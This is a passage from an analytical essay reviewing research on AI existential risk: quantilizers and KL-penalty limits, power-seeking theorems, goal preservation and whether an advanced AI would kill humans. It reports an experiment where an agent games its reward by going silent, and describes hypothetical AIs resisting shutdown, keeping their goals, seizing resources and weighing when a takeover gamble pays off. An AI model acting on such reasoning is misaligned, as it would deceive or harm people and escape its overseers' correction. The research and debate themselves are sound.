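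The cap on the risk therefore has to use the distribution that the steering process actually draws from. Kwa's critics suggested that this distribution would be inhuman for a mature AI too, because physics would impose many of its constraints. One of them replied that if a machine produces bizarre results because it samples from a bizarre distribution, the problem is in the machine, not the wish. On that view, what matters about an AI is which kinds of plan its training makes likely.

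The pump also has a limit, because it breaks down on wishes that are too improbable. Suppose one run in a thousand ends in a breakdown. A wish much less likely than that would mostly produce breakdowns, so the pump could provide only about 10 bits of steering. If the default extinction risk were one in a million, no wish could then raise it much above 0.1%. An AI that plans well has no comparable built-in limit.

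### When killing people makes the task easier

*The murderous shortcut* (2024), a later post by Kwa, shows that targets of similar size can carry very different risks. In its model, an AI has to build a tower of N Lego bricks in N steps while a human operator is present. At each step, it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability almost 1/2. Safety training has left a probability of p = 10⁻²⁰ that it kills the operator and places a normal brick. The model then keeps only the sequences in which the AI finishes the tower, just as the Outcome Pump keeps only the futures that fit a wish.

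In one version of the game, both kinds of brick are acceptable. The probability that the operator survives, given a finished tower, is:

**1 ÷ (1 + 2p)ᴺ**

Killing the operator is only one more way to place a brick, so it hardly helps build the tower. The operator becomes more likely to die than to survive only after about 35 billion billion steps. Building a tower of 1,000 bricks takes 1,000 bits of optimization power, far beyond the point where the cap disappears, but the risk of murder is only about 2 in 10¹⁷.

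In another version, the clumsy operator knocks over the tower if the AI ever places a wobbly brick while they are alive. Before the murder, only normal bricks work. Afterward both kinds work, which doubles the number of ways to get through every later step. The probability of survival is now approximately:

**1 ÷ (1 + 4p(2ᴺ − 1))**

The risk of murder is about 0.005% for a tower of 50 bricks, 4% for 60, 60% for 65 and more than 99% for 75. To keep the operator safe through 1,000 steps, safety training would have to reduce p to around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Kwa considers impossible.

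These are two values of the same ratio, P(T | E) ÷ P(T | not E), which each step barely increases in the easy version and doubles in the hard version. Kwa expects actions that increase an AI's power to resemble the hard version. For example, an AI that copied itself onto 1,000 servers would have many more options for as long as the copies kept running. This is instrumental convergence expressed as probabilities, and it provides a mechanism for Bensinger's claim about random plans, which counting plans did not.

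The model leaves out a lot, including anyone watching the AI and any dependence between its steps. Kwa describes the result as "mostly just interesting" and not directly concerning. The model also assumes that a living operator makes the task harder at every step. But people often make tasks easier, for instance by supplying parts or fixing mistakes, and the same arithmetic would then make survival more likely as the task grew longer.

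### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a type of agent, called a *quantilizer*, with a limit on how far it can depart from a trusted starting point. It begins with a base distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in its position, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, using the base weights. MIRI's post *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, since the utility function pushes it toward useful actions and the base distribution keeps those actions closer to ordinary ones.

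When q is 0.1, the quantilizer throws away 90% of the base distribution and scales up what is left by a factor of ten. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. It follows that for any kind of harm:

**expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the base distribution ÷ q**

A 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as harmful, on average, as acting on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This is the same inequality as the cap on extinction risk, with q in place of P(T). The bound is useful because designers can apply it without knowing what the harm is or how to measure it, as long as they trust that the base distribution rarely causes it.

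Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and only the one with the highest score would kill everyone. A random draw from the base distribution picks it 0.1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random among the best 100, so the risk is 1%. A maximizer picks it every time. If there were a million actions and the lethal one still scored highest, the risk would fall to 0.001% for the 0.1-quantilizer and stay at 100% for the maximizer.

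The bound does not limit a maximizer, because maximizing corresponds to letting q shrink toward zero, and 1/q then grows without limit. A maximizer puts all its probability on one action, however rare that action is in the base distribution. A penalty for unusual actions may not fix this. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of usefulness and similarity to humans still settles on a single action. If actions vary continuously, each exact action has a base probability of zero, and the possible loss has no limit.

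Limiting the danger this way also limits how useful a quantilizer can be. If a task has a one in a million chance of success under the base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance. To succeed reliably it would need a q of about one in a million, and it could then be up to a million times as dangerous as the base distribution. That risk is worth taking if lethal actions are much rarer in the base distribution than successful ones. They may well be, given how few of the things people do could end humanity, but Kwa's harder tower game shows how success can become the rarer of the two when a task is long.

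Many small decisions can also add up to a lot of steering. Ten decisions by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was before. Taylor's example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Either choice is ordinary, but if another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and runs the file after a million minutes, the trades could encode a dangerous AI. A limit on each trade wouldn't rule that out, so the limit has to cover the whole sequence.

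Taylor also identified a problem with base distributions in which ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Their average may look harmless because the benefits cancel out the harms. If the score reflects neither effect, a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey proves that quantilizing offers the best guarantee if there is a limit to how far an action's true value can exceed its score. If neither that excess nor the hidden harm is limited, the only safe strategy is to imitate the demonstrations exactly. The bound suits human extinction better than harm in general because the chance of extinction is never below zero, so no benefit can cancel it out. A quantilizer's risk of causing extinction is therefore at most 1/q times the base risk.

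Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulations, each with a score that only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so the optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned points for leaning forward, so the optimizer made it fall over. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than the optimizer in all three, by the designer's standard. The strictest quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and the pinball game. The theory made a guarantee only for the pinball game, so the experiments support it only modestly. Carey's quantilizers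 also learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts and only approximated the definition of a quantilizer.

MIRI suggests that an agent looking for a merely adequate solution might build a maximizer to find one. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do so if its base distribution gave a low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer. That requires a good base distribution and a way to train the system to follow it. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who proposes a different kind of cautious AI said that quantilizers are a cool idea, but that how to train one is an open problem.

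### When the base distribution is a guess

Developers of language models already use something similar to a quantilizer. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average amount of evidence the new model's output gives that it came from the new model rather than the original. For a q-quantilizer, this divergence is at most log₂(1/q) bits.

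Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this protection is weaker than it looks. Developers trust the behavior of careful people, but they only have a model that predicts those people. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible predictor can't rule out many actions that those people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. A reward-seeking agent can then exploit that probability.

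The proof uses an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the behavior it has seen and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, then switches to pursuing near-maximal reward. Both fit all past data equally well, so the data doesn't change their relative weights. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. About Δ bits of steering are therefore enough to turn an imitation of careful people into something close to a maximizer.

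More training data helps very little. As the data comes to include some of the simple events that had never happened before, the simplest one left takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could depart from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats, which is about 14 or 29 bits. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used much of the 20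 nats at the start, but staying silent afterward used almost none. A longer conversation therefore let the agent stay silent for longer with almost the same total departure from the original model.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in even that share of the conversations people collect for training. In automated comparisons, the original model's teaching beat the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment involved no danger to humans and didn't test the claim that near-maximal reward is simple to describe, but it does support the claim that a small budget is enough to produce a lasting change to behavior that people wouldn't show.

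For extinction risk, this undermines the most reassuring feature of a quantilizer. Real people may take lethal actions extremely rarely, but the bound applies to the predictor's estimate of how often they do, which could be much higher. Cohen and his co-authors propose a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of those models is correct, no action gets more probability than the people themselves would give it, and an action they would never take gets none. When the models disagree, some probability is left over, and the system asks a person for help with that probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this predictor, and the researchers expect that even a good one would perform worse than an unrestricted AI.

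## Whether randomly chosen goals favor taking resources

Bostrom left open how wide a range of goals favors acquiring resources. Several researchers have tried to find out by supposing an AI gets its goal at random and asking what it would probably do.

### One ending against three

Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single final state, where the AI stays forever. The right door leads to a room from which it can reach any of three other final states. Each of the four final states gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies behind the right door with probability 3/4. If going left means shutdown and the right door leads to 999 other final states, 99.9% of random goals favor going right, even if the AI has no fear of death.

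Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a much more general version. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Each has a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

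They define the power of a state s as follows:

**power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [best total reward from s − reward for s itself]**

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A state where the agent can either stay put or settle in one neighboring state has a power of 2/3 when γ is close to 1, the average of the higher of two draws.

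The definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that, under this definition, you would have the power to win a lottery, because some way of choosing a ticket picks the winner.

### What "most" means

The theorems count rearrangements of rewards, so they don't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest number is behind the right door. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function you start with, at least as many of its rearrangements agree with the inequality as disagree. They compare this to a vote that the right door can't lose.

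The proof relies on a symmetry. The right side *contains a copy* of the left side if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. Here, one can swap the left door's final state with any of the three on the right. If a reward function makes going left better, its highest reward is on the left, and the swap moves it to the right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favors the left has at least one matching reward function that favors the right.

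For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, the theorem compares the states or cycles of states in which the agent could end up, so it applies to shutdown, which Turner and colleagues represent as a state the agent can never leave. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost is about to catch the player if it moves left. Going left leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

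The theorem guarantees less than the figure of 3/4 suggests, because "at least as many" allows a tie. The researchers leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps would produce a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Goals that are easy to satisfy also weaken the tendency. Suppose three of the four final states give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In one of the four possible arrangements, the agent prefers the right door. In the other three, it can get a reward of 1 through either door.

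The option with more power isn't always the better choice, either. In another of their examples, an agent can head for a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. For two thirds of random goals, the second is the better choice, because the first is a longer route to the endings that both states can reach.

Keeping options open can protect things. An AI that breaks a vase gives up every future in which the vase is intact, so most reward functions favor not breaking it immediately. By the same reasoning, most random goals would give an AI some reason not to kill people right away, since it could still kill them later but might not be able to bring them back. This reason would disappear once the AI settled on an ending without people. The AI would also have a reason to act sooner if people might switch it off.

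### Equal weights again

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" weights every rearrangement equally, although some may be more likely to occur than others. This applies the principle of indifference to goals instead of outcomes. If developers could make 90% of their AIs rank shutdown first, those AIs would go left, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements favor going right. The researchers also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

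The count also depends on how finely one divides the states. Thorstad (2026) shows this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the AI counts sheep. The AI can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the right door still leads to three, the best of the 1,003 states lies in Dreamland for 99.7% of randomly chosen goals.

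One could conclude that most AIs would go and count sheep, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or that a sophisticated AI would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and care about them about as much as it cares about shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but it implies that the number of states is not a good guide to what an AI would choose. A defender could reply that real-world outcomes differ in ways that are relevant to many goals, such as how much of each kind of matter they contain. That seems right, but the argument then depends on which differences matter to the AIs that people actually build, rather than on the number of states.

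Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its goal. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad is lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, yet barely changes the chance that he commits a crime. He thinks a superintelligent AI would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

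The best reply is that Thorstad's values came from human biology and a human upbringing, which fairly reliably produce people who don't rob old ladies. Whether AI training is as reliable is an open question. Counting rearrangements doesn't settle it, because the count shows how many goals training would have to avoid but not how hard they are to avoid.

### Turner's reassessment

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his earlier blog post about these theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

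The theorems treat a reward function as the thing an agent tries to maximize. In practice, reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust the AI during training, and the resulting AI may not be trying to get reward at all. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained AIs might have, and how to weight them is a further question.

Turner and Tadepalli had already published a follow-up that no longer assumes optimal behavior. They consider ways of making decisions that range from optimal to random, including some that involve learning from an environment. They find that many of these are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing some input, such as the goal, can redirect the system from one set of outcomes to another. Retargetability is enough to produce the same tendency toward power. Turner writes in his note that the follow-up treats reward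 functions more realistically. But its results still describe what happens for most settings of the input, and developers who can redirect a system might manage to point it at something safe.

Turner and colleagues were more cautious in their 2021 paper than some who later used it. They wrote that trained systems are rarely optimal, that most real tasks involve information the agent can't observe, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power. The theorems do refute one objection, that only someone who imagines AIs as humanlike could expect them to avoid shutdown, because an optimal agent with no human instincts can have a reason to avoid it.

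### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia with randomly chosen desires. A *world* is a complete way things could turn out, including what Sia does. Sia's desires are a function D that scores each world by how well it satisfies Sia. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, as measured by D.

Gallow puts three conditions on our uncertainty about D. First, we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well. Second, Sia's satisfaction with a world is as likely to be a given amount above that expected level as the same amount below it. Third, learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

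The first result, Proposition 1, is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor the first act and infinitely many favor the second. So we can't be certain what Sia will do. For example, if Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop better technology would delay the delivery. Gallow describes the proposition as a warm-up, since Bostrom claims only that an AI is *likely* to pursue resources.

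A later result shows that, for any two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favor the first over the second as the reverse. Neither act is therefore more likely to be preferred when they are the only options, but with three or more, some acts can be more likely than others to be preferred over all the rest. Gallow finds three biases of this kind.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if its desires for each world follow the same bell curve. Suppose Sia has three options. Two lead to known worlds. The third spreads its probability so thinly over so many worlds that its expected utility is always close to average. Sia chooses the third only if both of the others are below average, which happens a quarter of the time. It chooses each of the other two 3/8 of the time. More generally, Gallow proves that in a choice among n acts, Sia has a probability of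 at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing any given act, so the third option's 1/4 is the lowest possible for three acts.

Sia also tends to prefer acts that allow more choices later. In one example, a different prize is offered each day, and Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires for each follow the same distribution, Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10, because the first prize has only a 1/10 chance of being the one Sia wants most. With four prizes the probability is 3/4, as in the example of the two doors.

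Finally, Sia tends to keep its desires. Suppose it could choose either a or b with its present desires, but would certainly choose a after changing them. There are then three possible worlds: Sia keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time. Gallow expects the same effect in many other decisions, and considers the tendency to keep one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

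These biases are weaker than they may sound. Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it from n acts is better than 1 in n. If Sia has 1,000 acts to choose from and picks one of them 0.5% of the time, that act is five times as likely as the average act, but Sia does something else 99.5% of the time. Gallow compares this to asking a person for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

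A bias toward more choices is not a bias toward survival either. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans start with a round of roulette, but only one starts with the safe option. Gallow concludes that if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things equal.

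### Similar worlds and better tools

Readers of an early draft of Gallow's paper objected to the condition that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. An AI that strongly desires a world with a trillion paperclips would probably also strongly desire one with a trillion and one. The bias against chance depends heavily on this condition. If an act is equally likely to lead to any of 100 worlds and desires are independent, its expected utility varies only a tenth as much as that of an act with a certain result. If the desires for any two of those worlds have a correlation of 0.9, it varies about 95% as much, and the bias nearly vanishes.

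This objection helps people who expect AIs to seek power, but it also reduces the bias toward having more choices. If the nine later prizes in the waiting game are almost identical, together they count for little more than one prize, and Sia's chance of waiting falls from 9/10 toward 1/2.

Another objection is that nothing in Gallow's models resembles seizing resources or building better technology. The equal-odds result compares complete plans, but the instrumental convergence thesis is about what many successful plans have in common. Suppose Sia has ten turns to move a counter along a line, by at most one step per turn. It can instead spend the first turn making a tool that lets it move the counter up to ten steps per turn. Without the tool it can reach 21 positions, and with the tool it can reach 181. If Sia cares only about the final position, and each of the 181 is equally likely to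 be its favorite, it needs the tool 88% of the time. When it doesn't need the tool, making it does no harm. Yet if we compare any particular plan that includes the tool with any particular plan that doesn't, each is still equally likely to beat the other.

The example assumes that Sia cares only about results. Gallow allows it to care about everything that happens along the way, because a real AI that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to stop calculating to take over the world. If desires are random over complete histories, a first step has an advantage only if more histories follow from it or if it makes them more predictable. Greater control over results then gives no advantage in itself. A tool might give Sia more choices later but make its future less predictable, and Gallow's propositions don't show which effect would be larger.

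But a goal drawn at random over complete histories would be very strange, because it would depend as much on the order in which Sia moved the counter as on where the counter ended up. People mostly build AIs to get results, so resources are probably more useful to real AIs than to Sia. This is a reason to worry about resource-seeking, but it relies on knowing something about real AIs' goals, which makes the random draw less relevant.

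### Keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler raise a separate challenge to the case for goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. The agent hasn't abandoned anything before the change, and it can't be irrational for failing to pursue the goal afterward, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, rationality about means doesn't require an AI to protect its goals.

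A defender can reply that an agent that maximizes expected utility uses its current goal to judge whether to change that goal. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and expects to make a million if it keeps this goal but none if it adopts another. It judges changing its goal as it would any other act, by the expected consequences, and finds them worse. Sia in Gallow's example decides the same way.

This reply seems right for maximizers, whether or not changing its goal would make an AI irrational. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the claim that *every* rational agent would protect its goals. An AI might let people modify it if it only looked for means to whatever it currently wanted, without evaluating changes to its goal. That would make it easier to correct, but would not prevent harm from the goal it had in the meantime.

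### Lotteries and absolute power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, finds more truth in the claim that random goals favor power. His agents also maximize expected utility, but he assumes less about how their goals are distributed. He assumes that swapping any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that every region of possible goals has a positive probability, and that the probability of an agent being indifferent to everything is zero.

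Tarsney measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* available to it, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could produce by following some strategy. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also extends the range of lotteries in every direction, it is chosen with probability 1, because the agent can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

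This covers several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival leaves it at least as much choice. Free information can't remove any lottery, because the agent can always ignore the information. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can expand an agent's range in every direction, though he says this involves quite a bit of idealization.

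Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. The ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up is useful by definition, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody expects superintelligent AIs to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results have practical consequences. In his model, any agent will accept some sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that expands the agent's range in every direction.

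The weakness of these results is that real choices rarely offer more of everything. Most options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents tend to choose. His proof uses two kinds of control. With the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome and then face an equal chance of each of the others. With the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

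| The agent's goal | Eliminate one outcome | Triple one outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants a lower chance of the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a higher chance of the one good outcome. Which option random agents tend to prefer therefore depends on how common each type is. Tarsney's conditions treat the outcomes symmetrically, but they don't determine how common each type is.

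The problem disappears for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position serves any goal better, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. His results therefore predict more about an AI that has a good chance of controlling everything than about an AI with many rivals, which would run great risks by seeking power.

### From wanting power to killing people

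Even if nearly all random goals favored more power, that wouldn't show that an AI would kill everyone. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls the third claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an argument that AI would permanently disempower humanity would need a further step to show that it would cause extinction.

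Turner and colleagues come closest to this conclusion when they conjecture that optimal agents that care almost as much about the far future as about the present would accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. They don't prove it, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking would disempower others. Thorstad objects that their results about shutdown don't show that an AI would disempower people, because resisting shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. One can reply that people who might switch an AI off are an obstacle to almost any goal it has, so resisting them could itself be a motive to disempower them. How much harm follows would depend on whether the AI had an easier way to protect itself, such as copying itself to other computers.

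Gallow's biases don't clearly count for or against killing people. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to kill them could depend on how they fought back, which would leave more to chance. Eliminating a threat might give Sia more choices later, but other agents also create choices, so Sia might have fewer without them.

An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which seems more realistic for people and an AI that wanted the whole planet. But the theorem about absolute power doesn't account for what others want, so it can't show that such an AI would have to remove people to get what it wanted.

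Tarsney thinks it would be most informative to calculate how often an AI would seek power when its chances were limited and failure was costly. A simple version is possible. Let the AI's best outcome be worth 1 and its worst outcome 0. Suppose that a successful takeover brings the best outcome and a failed one brings the worst. If the AI expects u from not trying, it gains by trying only if:

**probability of success > u**

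If there are many outcomes, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the AI has no influence over which one occurs, then u is about 0.5. Such an AI would gamble if its chance of success were better than even. If it could get 0.9 by cooperating with people, it would need a better than 90% chance of success, but if it expected only 0.01, a 2% chance would be enough. The decision of an AI that is unsure of winning therefore depends heavily on how much of what it wants it could get while leaving people alone.

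## Whether leaving humans alive would cost an AI too much

Suppose an AI has become far more powerful than humanity, and its goals aren't about people. Whether people survive then depends on what the AI would lose by leaving them alive and whether it has any reason to accept that loss.

### Fuel, rivals and horses

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them because they are both a resource and a threat, two reasons Bensinger also gives. Living things contain energy that an AI could burn to think or build faster. The AI might also enclose the Sun in a shell of solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth even if the AI never touched a human body. People are a threat because they could build a rival AI, and Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent that.

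One objection is that far more energy is available outside the biosphere. Soares replies that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to harvest. This is right for an AI that doesn't care about people, but the gain is small. Soares recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that held across the whole planet, the Sun emits the same total in less than half a millisecond. The biosphere would be useful as fuel mainly before the AI had collectors in space.

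Another objection is that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies, as he and Yudkowsky do elsewhere, that cows are safe only until people can do better without them. He adds that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners. He thinks many horses are still alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around wouldn't kill them either, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

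The survival of some horses also supports Soares's critics. Most people give horses little thought, yet human fondness for them is enough to keep millions alive.

### A very small share

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares hadn't estimated how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. If so, even a very weak preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%.

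Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, agreed with nearly all of this. He added that it is misleading to tell people they will almost certainly all die if they probably won't, because many care much more about their families' survival than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people, and that it would take a further argument to show that AIs would be like that.

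The sunlight that reaches the Earth gives a sense of the scale. The Earth blocks a disk of area πR², where R is its radius. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun. In meters:

**Earth's share = R² ÷ 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Human bodies alone need far less. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

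Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), argues that an AI would not give up the sunlight that reaches Earth just because it is a small share of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, but Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth would have slightly less of everything else it wanted, and it would have no reason to accept this unless it cared about something on Earth.

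Yudkowsky's answer defeats the claim that the Earth is safe simply because the solar system is large. He openly assumes that the AI has no concern for people. He adds that if an AI did care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, since a fraction of the Earth's sunlight would be enough to keep everyone alive. But the size still affects how much an AI would have to care. An AI with no concern for people wouldn't give up even a trillionth of the Sun's energy, while one willing to give them a millionth would be giving about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

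Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault does give to charity, and one put the total at around $100 million. As a share of his wealth, that is more than a million times what the Earth would need. Yudkowsky had tried to answer this objection in advance by noting that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that.

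This is another counting argument, this time about ways to spend money, and it works only if the spending is random. One reader replied that humanity differs from most possible causes because it already exists, so the AI can't avoid choosing what happens to it. Another reader imagined a distant successor to today's AIs that had countless earlier AIs to consider as well as humans, and saw no reason for it to favor the humans.

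### Resources, delay and danger

The sunlight figure covers only the resources people use. Sparing people could also slow the AI down and leave it with potential enemies. These disadvantages differ greatly in size and are largest at different times.

Once an AI can use the rest of the solar system, keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of its resources. It could lose more through delay. Rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate, which Christiano considers a more plausible way for people to die than a Dyson sphere. To avoid that, the AI would have to grow more slowly at first or move people somewhere safe. During the delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies permanently out of its reach. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI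 safety organization, expects less than a month and estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what the AIs could eventually reach.

A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than choosing apples 1% of the time. The AI with a linear goal in the budget example behaves in much the same way.

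Another reader imagines an AI that values the use of a star at 1,000 points and loses one point for each person it kills. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. It would therefore leave people the Sun, but it would kill them to avoid a delay that would lose it a galaxy of billions of stars.

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to use about a billionth of one's resources, however much that achieves. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics thought this concern was a human quirk that a more advanced mind would be unlikely to share.

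Competition could make an AI lose much more by delaying. If several AIs are racing and each doubles its industry every week, one that pauses for four weeks ends up with a sixteenth of what its rivals have. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Impatience also makes delay worse for an AI. One that valued the future 5% less with each year would lose about 0.4% of what it cared about by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt notes that very impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

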